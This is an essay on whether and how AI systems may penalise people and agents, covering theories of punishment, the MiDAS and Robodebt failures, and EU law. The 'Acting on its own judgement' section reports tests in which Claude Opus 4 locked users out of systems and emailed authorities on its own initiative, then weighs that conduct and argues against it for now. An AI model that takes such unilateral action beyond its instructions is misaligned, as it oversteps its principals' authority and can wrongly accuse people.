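An AI can transmit its principal's condemnation of a fraudster even if it can't mean what it says. A judge who privately thinks the law against shoplifting is silly still condemns a shoplifter by convicting him, because the conviction counts by virtue of her office, whatever she feels. Feinberg's definition allows for this, since the disapproval may belong to those in whose name she acts. Some people will object that an AI must mean its condemnation, but that requirement would also rule out many human officials.

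But an AI can transmit a human judgement only if people have made one. Suppose a marketplace's staff have decided that selling fakes on purpose is fraud and deserves a ban. Their software finds that a seller did this and sends her a message saying so. If the finding is right, the message is the staff's, because they have condemned what she did even though they have never heard of her. If the software bans another seller for "disrespect", a category it invented, no person has condemned what that seller did. The same is true if the staff would withdraw the accusation as soon as they read the file.

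Duff's theory is more demanding, because it treats punishment as part of a conversation. When an enforcer tells a seller she is a cheat, someone must be ready to consider her answer, defend the accusation to her, and withdraw it if she is right, even if people approved the message beforehand.

Many sanctions don't involve condemnation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* notes that Feinberg counted parking tickets, demotions and failing grades as such penalties. A marketplace that moves late shippers down its search results imposes a similar penalty. It needs authority over the search results, but no one has to disapprove of the shippers.

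### Regulation without blame

Lacey and Pickard, in *Why Standing to Blame May be Lost*, think that even criminal law exists more to regulate than to blame people. Regulation, as they see it, includes reducing harm and helping offenders to change. Many legal systems have strict liability offences, which require no fault.

They give the example of parents who go out and leave their son in charge, with instructions to send his younger sister to her room if she misbehaves. He provokes her until she starts throwing furniture, then sends her to her room. He is in no position to blame her, because he helped cause the tantrum. But he still has the authority to send her to her room, and his parents would be angrier if he had let her wreck the house. Similarly, a marketplace that once sold fake chargers under its own brand would sound hypocritical if it called a seller a disgrace, but it could still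 suspend her.

Delegation can also fail in this example, either because the son is too young for the job or because the parents are so abusive that they have no authority to pass on. For an AI enforcer, we would need to ask whether it is fit for the task and whether whoever assigned the task had the right to do so.

Lacey and Pickard distinguish the detached judgement that someone is responsible from "affective" blame, which includes anger, contempt and scorn. They draw on therapy, where clinicians hold patients responsible for harmful behaviour because patients need to believe they can change it. If clinicians show contempt, patients often lose trust or hope and drop out. A language model can write contemptuous messages whether or not it feels anything, so a lack of feeling would not be enough to make it suited to this approach.

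Retributivists reply that proportionate anger shows how seriously we take a wrong and respects the victim. A buyer who lost her savings to fraud may reasonably want more than a change to the seller's status in a database, but people can condemn the fraud, so the software that restricts the seller doesn't have to. Lacey and Pickard's view therefore removes the objection that machines can't blame, at least for most sanctions, but it leaves open where the authority to regulate comes from.

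### Consent to the rules

Most sanctions that AI systems impose today rely on consent. For example, a seller accepts terms that allow a marketplace to suspend her for selling fakes, and the marketplace uses software to carry out the suspension.

Some philosophers have tried to justify criminal punishment in a similar way, arguing that someone who knowingly commits a crime tacitly consents to the legal consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three objections. Many offenders don't know what the penalty is, so they can't have consented to it. An offender could also explicitly refuse consent. And the theory can't rule out cruel penalties, because anyone who broke a law that carried one would have consented to it.

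The first two objections are weaker against a marketplace, because the seller clicked to accept the terms and could have sold elsewhere. But hardly anyone reads such terms, so her click is good evidence of consent only to penalties that a seller would expect, such as a suspension or a modest fee. The objection about cruelty applies in full. It is better to treat the click as permission only for terms that reasonable sellers would accept if they read them.

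Consent also covers only the people who gave it and the measures they agreed to. If the terms let the marketplace suspend accounts, it can use software to do this, just as it could use staff, provided that it takes responsibility for the result. Those terms don't justify telling a seller's landlord that the seller is a fraud. A shopping agent whose principal never accepted the terms is like Locke's foreigner. The marketplace can block the agent to protect its sellers, but it can't claim money from the principal beyond compensation for any damage the agent did.

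When one company controls most of a market, sellers can't realistically refuse its terms, so their consent does much less to justify its authority over them. The company then needs another basis for that authority, such as public rules that limit what it may do.

### Delegation by a public body

A speed camera enforces a rule that a legislature made, and a public authority is responsible for the fine. The driver never agreed to the camera in particular, but if the state may fine speeding drivers, it may use a camera to catch them.

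Decisions that need judgement are harder to delegate. Imagine a city hires a company whose AI fines shops for misleading advertisements. The city can't write a rule for every advertisement, so the AI has to decide what counts as misleading. Thorburn points out that the directors of a private security firm must consider their shareholders whenever the contract with the state doesn't settle what to do. If the company earned a share of each fine, it would have a reason to build an AI that finds many advertisements misleading. A city that ran the AI itself would avoid the conflict with shareholders, though it might still want the money from fines.

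For a fine to count as the city's act, officials should choose the standard it applies, be able to see the reasons for it and overrule it, and publicly take the blame when it is wrong. This is achievable for small fines, which condemn nobody. Prison is different because it takes away a basic right and expresses serious condemnation. Harel and Thorburn disagree about which of these matters more, but both give grounds for requiring a public official to decide whether to imprison someone, even if an AI helped prepare the decision.

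A public body can't pass on more authority than it has. Lacey and Pickard argue that a sufficiently authoritarian state has power over its people but no authority to hold them to account. An AI working for such a state wouldn't gain that authority by being accurate.

### Acting on its own judgement

An AI might also report or restrict someone when nobody has asked it to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes tests in which the model found users doing something seriously wrong. When testers gave it access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", it often locked users out of systems it could reach, or emailed the evidence to journalists and law enforcement. In one test, set at a drug company that was falsifying clinical trial data, it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

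Nobody in these tests had told the model to report anyone. A company that tells a new employee to show initiative hasn't asked the employee to report it, though it has little reason to complain if the employee reports a real crime. Anthropic thought such intervention might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

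The model in the drug company test at least acted on its view of right and wrong, but an AI could also start an official process for no good reason. For example, a shopping agent that tries to complete every form it comes across might send the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Detectives may waste days on it, and an innocent person may come under suspicion.

Developers' published guidance now largely rules out such reports. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that an AI could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission after exhausting other options, but tells Claude to treat this as ruled out for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models not to make enforcing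 laws or morality a goal of their own, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. Both companies let their models refuse to help and explain why.

The falsified trial is the best case for allowing more. Patients may die if the drug reaches the market. The AI may be the only uninvolved witness, and the people it could warn inside the company are the ones committing the fraud. We would admire a human employee who told the regulator. Locke's argument that a law is useless if nobody can enforce it seems to apply here, as does Thorburn's view that a private person who fights off an attacker may act in the state's place because no official can get there in time. A report is also much milder than a sanction, since it leaves the verdict to the regulator.

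That last point is right, and it distinguishes the two things Claude Opus 4 did. It emailed the regulator evidence for someone else to judge, but it also locked users out, imposing a burden based on its own verdict. If an AI is ever to act without being asked, it should start with reporting.

But the appeal to necessity is weaker than it looks, because self-defence is for attacks that leave no time to find an official, and a drug trial usually takes months, which gives a person time to check the evidence. The AI also sees only part of the situation. The files may belong to a training exercise, or a competitor may have planted them to start an investigation. A human employee can ring a colleague, look around the laboratory and testify later. She also has a reason to be sure, because she risks her job if she is wrong, while an AI risks nothing comparable. Since the same model works for millions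 of people, even a small tendency to suspect them wrongly would produce many false accusations.

For now, the reply seems stronger, although the prohibition will let some frauds continue that an AI could have exposed. Developers could reduce this harm by setting up a channel in advance through which an AI could send evidence to a trained person, who would decide whether to tell the authorities. The channel would have to lead outside the company that uses the AI, since that company might be the culprit. Users would also need to know about the channel before they shared anything. The AI would then be acting on delegated authority, and a person would be responsible for each report.

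### Will people accept it?

Leibo and colleagues ask whether machines should sanction people. They think light forms could be acceptable, such as explaining a norm, telling someone off or refusing a request. Their example is an artificial teacher that could help a class of disruptive children learn how to behave. They also point out that chatbots already do some of this when they challenge or correct users.

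The AI teacher seems acceptable partly because parents and schools already have authority over the children and could give it some of that authority. Leibo and colleagues are much less comfortable with a government ordering every chatbot to rebuke impolite adults, and they call this "relatively dystopian" for a liberal democracy. Each rebuke would be trivial, but together they would let the government supervise private conversation. They therefore want a governance structure that decides what machines may sanction. They also think people must be able to sanction machines, or the machines' norms could drift away from human values.

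*What Happens When Robots Punish?* (Jois and Wagner, 2021) tested how people respond to punishment by a machine. Forty people wore a wooden robotic frame on their shoulders and arms while they sorted coloured chips, with a $3 bonus for sorting 40 in two minutes. After each mistake, a recorded voice told them to stop for ten seconds. In one of the two rounds, the frame also locked their arms. Half of the participants knew that the robot was deciding when to punish them. For the other half, the experimenter pressed a button to punish them, and the recorded voice was the experimenter's.

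People complied with every punishment in 30 of 40 rounds when a human was in charge, but in only 21 of 40 when a robot was. They also made about two more mistakes per round under the robot. Jois and Wagner suggest that people may not grant a robot the social authority to punish.

The experimenter could press the button only when the software had detected a mistake, so both groups faced the same automatic verdicts. People may have taken these verdicts more seriously when a person seemed responsible for them. But the result is weak, because the researchers hadn't planned to analyse compliance and the 40 rounds in each group came from only 20 people. People under the robot also made more mistakes and so received more punishments, which gave them more chances to disobey at least once.

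Other evidence is more favourable to machines. Jois and Wagner describe an experiment in which a robot asked pedestrians to stop using their phones while walking. More of them complied when the robot approached like a security guard about to tell someone off than when it approached in a friendly way. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan and colleagues showed US Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. The users considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms, but their judgements of legitimacy depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it. People who have just lost an account usually disagree with the decision, so they may be the hardest to convince that it was legitimate.

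*Castigation by Robot* (2022), a chapter also from Penn State, argues that positions of authority often require the ability to punish, so robots in those positions must have it too. But one could also argue that if a job requires the power to punish and nobody can properly give a robot that power, someone else should do the job, or at least that part of it. A library robot, for example, could ask people to be quiet but leave throwing them out to the librarian.

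Acceptance differs from authority, since people can obey a bully who has no authority and ignore a traffic warden who does. But acceptance matters to an enforcer that needs cooperation, and researchers could test whether delegation improves it. They could repeat the chip-sorting experiment with the robot in charge in both conditions. The experimenter would tell only half of the participants that she had set the robot's rules, would answer for its mistakes and could overrule it.

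## What does an AI enforcer owe those it may wrongly penalise?

An enforcer that is entitled to impose penalties will still impose some by mistake. When few agents break a rule, most of those it penalises may be innocent, even if its detector rarely flags innocent agents.

Suppose 1,000 sellers trade on a marketplace and ten of them sell fakes. The detector catches 20% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest sellers. It will flag two cheats and about 20 honest sellers, so ten out of every eleven sellers it flags have done nothing wrong. If *b* is the share of sellers who cheat, and *p* and *f* are again the chances of catching a cheat and of wrongly flagging an honest seller, the share of flagged sellers who are guilty is

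*bp* / [*bp* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Here about 9% of the detector's flags are correct. If half the sellers cheated, the same detector would flag 100 cheats and ten honest sellers, and 91% of its flags would be correct. The marketplace can't tell from the detector's error rates alone how many of its penalties are mistaken. Successful deterrence also lowers the share of flags that are correct. If five of the ten cheats stop, the detector will flag one cheat and still about 20 honest sellers.

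A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose staff examine a charger from each flagged seller, and they confirm 90% of the real breaches and 10% of the false alarms. About two cheats and two honest sellers would still face a penalty. Deterrence weakens only slightly, because staff let go only one in ten of the cheats the detector caught.

But suppose the staff rely on a supplier database that the detector also uses, and don't look at any chargers. If errors in that database caused half of the false flags, the staff will confirm all of those flags, along with 10% of the rest.

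| | Cheats penalised | Honest sellers penalised | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 2.0 | 19.8 | 9% |
| With an independent second check | 1.8 | 2.0 | 48% |
| With a check that repeats half the false flags | 1.8 | 10.9 | 14% |

A review of the verdict by a second copy of the same language model is probably closer to the last row, because both copies are likely to misread an invoice in the same way.

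### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began to use a program called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, which takes its facts from the claimants' complaint, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. MiDAS spread a claimant's earnings for a quarter evenly over every week in it, even if she had truthfully reported no income in some weeks.
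2. If the result didn't match her claim, MiDAS put a questionnaire in her online account. It asked, for example, whether she had intentionally given false information, but didn't tell her why the agency suspected her.
3. If she chose certain answers, or didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded that she had committed fraud on purpose.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount. She had 30 days to appeal.

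Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and drew $300 a week in benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would record her as earning $500 every week, so she would seem to have hidden $4,000. If she missed the questionnaire, she would owe $2,400 in benefits and $9,600 in penalties.

The state later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed the fraud findings in 85% of the 40,195 cases decided by software alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which investigators had taken part. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The better-known error rate of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review that covered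 only some of the cases.

According to the agency, the claimants in most of the reversals had still received too much money but hadn't intended any fraud. MiDAS had inferred intent from a mismatch in the records, which is like banning the charger seller because the log shows that she didn't deliver, when her supplier had collapsed.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down an early batch of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, and 72% of those reversals concerned findings based on averaged wages. The staff were supposed to be a second check, but they had worked from the same misleading figures as the software. In another 15% of the reversals, reaching the claimant and obtaining new information was enough to overturn the finding.

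Most of the faults were in the policy. People at the agency chose to average wages and to treat silence as an admission, and MiDAS carried out those choices. But *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) also describes technical failures. The agency didn't transfer all its old records accurately, and MiDAS didn't take in newer paper documents. According to the complaint, the system also sent some questionnaires to dormant accounts and never sent others. By then the agency had laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, so few people were left to notice these errors.

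The complaint alone doesn't settle what notice people received. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found that the four remaining claimants had each received a questionnaire and two notices before they lost any money. The notices gave the reason for the finding and allowed 30 days to protest. The court held two supervisors immune because no earlier case had clearly ruled out such a procedure, but it left open whether the procedure was constitutional. At least some people therefore had a proper route of appeal and still received a fraud finding that they disputed only later.

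The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015, and a 2017 law now requires human involvement. After its review, the state set out to refund more than $20.8 million. It also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a seven-year class action, but a filing deadline excluded everyone whose money it had first collected before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In a separate case that Gilman describes, the parties agreed on $55 million for people who had to repay benefits while their appeals were pending.

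### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government made the averaging mistake on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019. It took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Anyone whose average was higher had to explain the difference or owe the government money. The claims went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so people might have to show what they had earned in a single fortnight years earlier.

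According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It recovered roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking it from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Because the government was demanding repayment and not imposing fines, the demands were formally closer to compensation than to punishment. But each one implied that the person had misreported their income, and it cost them money they often didn't owe.

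In this case the software did the arithmetic correctly, but the government used people's average income when the law required their actual fortnightly income. A clerk using the same method would have made the same error, but software made it possible to repeat it hundreds of thousands of times.

Several safeguards that could have stopped the scheme failed. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal sent to the cabinet didn't mention averaging. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the government kept the scheme going. In 2017 the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

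Each successful appeal to the tribunal removed one debt but left the rule in place for everyone else. Gilman argues more generally that individual hearings can't correct an error that a system repeats across thousands of cases. An enforcer should therefore treat several successful appeals on the same ground as evidence against the rule, suspend the rule, and recheck the cases of everyone already penalised under it.

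The government eventually cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected. It also paid A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, A$475 million of it for compensation, though the judge said that no sum could make up for the suffering. Many people who had money taken can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss, or apply for more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

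### How many mistakes do appeals find?

Appeals resolved 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total. The other 62,784 cases were not appealed. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them and reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest. Yet tens of thousands of unappealed findings stood until the state itself looked for mistakes.

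Something similar may be true of online platforms. The European Commission counts about 50 million decisions that platforms reversed on appeal, or 30% of those appealed. But these include decisions about posts and listings, so they don't show how often platforms wrongly suspend accounts. The 30% is also not the error rate for all decisions. The overall rate could be lower, because fraudsters who expect to lose may not appeal. But honest sellers may also miss the notice or give up, and their cases never appear among the reversals.

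A marketplace that wants to know its error rate has to check decisions nobody has challenged. It could pick 200 suspensions at random each month and have staff judge them afresh, using evidence the software didn't have. If they found 30 mistakes, the marketplace could expect about 1,500 in every 10,000 suspensions. An outside auditor would be better, since the marketplace may not want to find a high error rate.

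### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives a suspended user several protections. For a seller on a large marketplace, the main ones apply in this order:

1. Before a suspension, Article 23 requires a warning if the platform is acting because she frequently posts clearly illegal content, such as listings for counterfeits. The suspension has to last a reasonable time. The platform must consider how many violations there were, what share of her activity they made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what she intended.
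2. When the restriction begins, Article 17 requires a clear and specific statement of reasons. It must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term that she supposedly broke, and the ways to challenge it. It must also explain what part automation played.
3. For at least six months afterwards, Article 20 lets her complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. If her complaint is sound, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay.

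These rules still allow software to make the original decision and to help with the complaint. The duty to warn applies to a seller of counterfeits, but not to one who only ships late, because late shipping breaks the marketplace's terms and is usually not illegal content. Nearly all moderation decisions enforce platforms' own terms, so most users probably can't rely on this duty. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 23, though they still have to give reasons.

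Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as it took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with safeguards, or when they have explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

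A company can't avoid the article by having a person approve decisions as a formality. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled that Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts for alleged fraud were solely automated, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in them.

Governments have begun to loosen these limits. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further. It lets software alone make significant decisions in most cases that don't involve sensitive data such as health records, as long as people can learn of the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

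The British approach is defensible if the later safeguards work. Michigan's experience suggests that human review adds less protection than one might hope when the reviewer looks at the same figures as the software, so requiring it can give false comfort. But Michigan's experience also shows how few people use a right of appeal. A law that relies on people to object should at least require the enforcer to audit cases in which nobody objected.

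The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official Australian inquiry, recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can check them, and consider giving a public body the power to audit such decisions. It also recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. If outside lawyers had been able to read Robodebt's averaging rule in 2015, they could have seen what was wrong with it from the rule itself, without evidence from 433,000 cases.

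### What each ground requires

A marketplace that bans a seller on the ground that she deserves it must hear her first, since she may be the only one who knows of an excuse. She can't offer one without knowing what she is accused of and why, so she needs notice and reasons before the verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the marketplace must withdraw the accusation as well as the ban. Some people in Michigan had trouble finding work because the fraud finding against them appeared on background checks, and a refund alone wouldn't have corrected that. The marketplace also owes the seller compensation because it wronged her, even if paying wouldn't prevent further mistakes.

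Consequentialists would weigh what each protection costs against the losses it prevents. Sellers must know the rule in advance or it can't deter them, but reviewing individual cases is justified only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose a detector flags 22 sellers, 20 of them honest, and each review costs $10. Reviewing all 22 costs $220 and spares 18 of the honest sellers. If each wrongful suspension would have cost a seller $300, the reviews save $5,400. If the penalty is a $3 late fee, they save $54 and aren't worth it. On this view, compensation is mainly a way to make the marketplace take its sellers' losses into account.

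On the quarantine model, an enforcer may have to act before giving a warning. If a seller is about to run off with her buyers' money, the marketplace should freeze it before telling her. But the marketplace then has to keep justifying the freeze. It should give its reasons immediately afterwards, and the freeze should lapse after a few days unless someone renews it on fresh evidence. The grounds for appeal also differ from those for a punishment. A seller who didn't act on purpose may not deserve punishment, but to lift a freeze she needs evidence that her next delivery will arrive, and having a new supplier might be enough.

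Under this model, the enforcer may even owe compensation to a blameless seller it restricted correctly, much as people may be compensated for wages lost in quarantine. A retributivist would compensate only those who didn't deserve their penalty, not a fraudster whose account the marketplace rightly froze.

If an enforcer's right to penalise rests on delegated authority, it has to undo anything it did beyond its mandate, even where it was accurate. The 2026 Robodebt settlement can pay people who, on a proper recalculation, owed at least as much as the government had taken from them, if they show that the unlawful demand caused them a loss. Such payments are hard to explain by desert or by the need to recover overpayments, but they make sense if a government has no business demanding money by a method that the law doesn't allow. For the same reason, an appeal has to reach someone who can overrule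 the software and decide whether it acted within its instructions.

A marketplace can't escape these demands by choosing whichever ground has the fewest requirements. If it tells a seller that she is banned for fraud, it claims that she did something blameworthy, so it should hear her first, even if its real purpose is to deter others. It can hold her payments to protect buyers while it waits for her answer. Both MiDAS and Robodebt treated a failure to reply as proof, although people fail to reply for many innocent reasons. A missing answer may justify keeping a temporary hold a little longer, but it is very weak evidence of intent.

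For late fees, an automatic notice and an easy refund are enough, provided the marketplace watches for patterns of wrongful fees, because a thousand wrongful $3 fees can be a sign of a bad rule even if none of them is worth a hearing.

Cancelling a penalty may not undo all its effects. A marketplace can reopen a toy shop's account in January, but it can't restore the lost Christmas sales. It can preserve the shop's ratings, listings and search position during a suspension so that the owner doesn't have to start again. It can also pay her the shop's average daily profit for each day it was wrongly closed, without making her prove the loss. Robodebt's fixed payments serve a similar purpose, though they came years late.

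### Which protections should an AI target have?

If the marketplace's software wrongly suspends an AI agent that sells chargers for a company, the company loses the income, so it should get the notice, the reasons, the right to appeal and any compensation. European law is similar for some of these protections. The Digital Services Act protects the companies and people who use a platform, but not their software. Article 22 of the GDPR protects only people, so a self-employed trader might be able to invoke it where a company couldn't.

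The agent itself also needs some notice for practical reasons. If it doesn't know that its listings have broken a rule, it may keep posting them or open a second account because the first seems faulty. The notice should be in a form the agent can process, with a copy to a person at the company, since the agent may fail to pass it on or be unable to if the suspension cut off its only communication channel.

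Hearing an AI agent before penalising it takes much less time and effort than hearing a person. The enforcer could send the agent the evidence and give it a minute to reply, perhaps with a supplier's invoice. In the market experiment, asking the two trading firms why they had specialised might have shown whether they were colluding or had an ordinary cost advantage. Some agents would lie, so the enforcer would have to check what they said, but an invoice that the supplier can confirm is useful even if the agent that sent it can't be trusted.

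An AI enforcer should treat an agent's confession as cautiously as a denial. A language model asked MiDAS's question about intentionally giving false information might answer "yes" because the wording suggests it did, or because it tends to apologise. The marketplace shouldn't hold the company to that answer. It should ask what the agent did and compare the reply with the agent's records.

Those records are also a reason to pause an agent instead of deleting it. The company may need the agent's logs, instructions and exact software version to show that the marketplace made a mistake. If the marketplace has shared the fraud finding with other sites, or used it to restrict copies of the agent, it has to correct the finding everywhere. Otherwise, one false finding could keep 50 copies restricted after the original has won its appeal.

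If appeals are easy to file, agents could file thousands of them and leave honest sellers waiting. The Digital Services Act lets platforms warn people who frequently make clearly unfounded complaints and then stop processing their complaints. A marketplace could also charge companies a small deposit for each appeal their agents file and return it unless the appeal was plainly baseless. It shouldn't charge a person who has lost her livelihood, because a $5 deposit that prevents careless automated appeals might also keep her from appealing.

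None of this depends on an AI agent having rights of its own. If agents can suffer, or come to have interests that differ from their principals', the company may be a poor representative. It might accept a penalty that hurts the agent but doesn't harm the company, or blame the agent for following the company's instructions. The agent would then need someone else to represent it, just as a court can appoint a guardian for a child whose parents have a conflict of interest.
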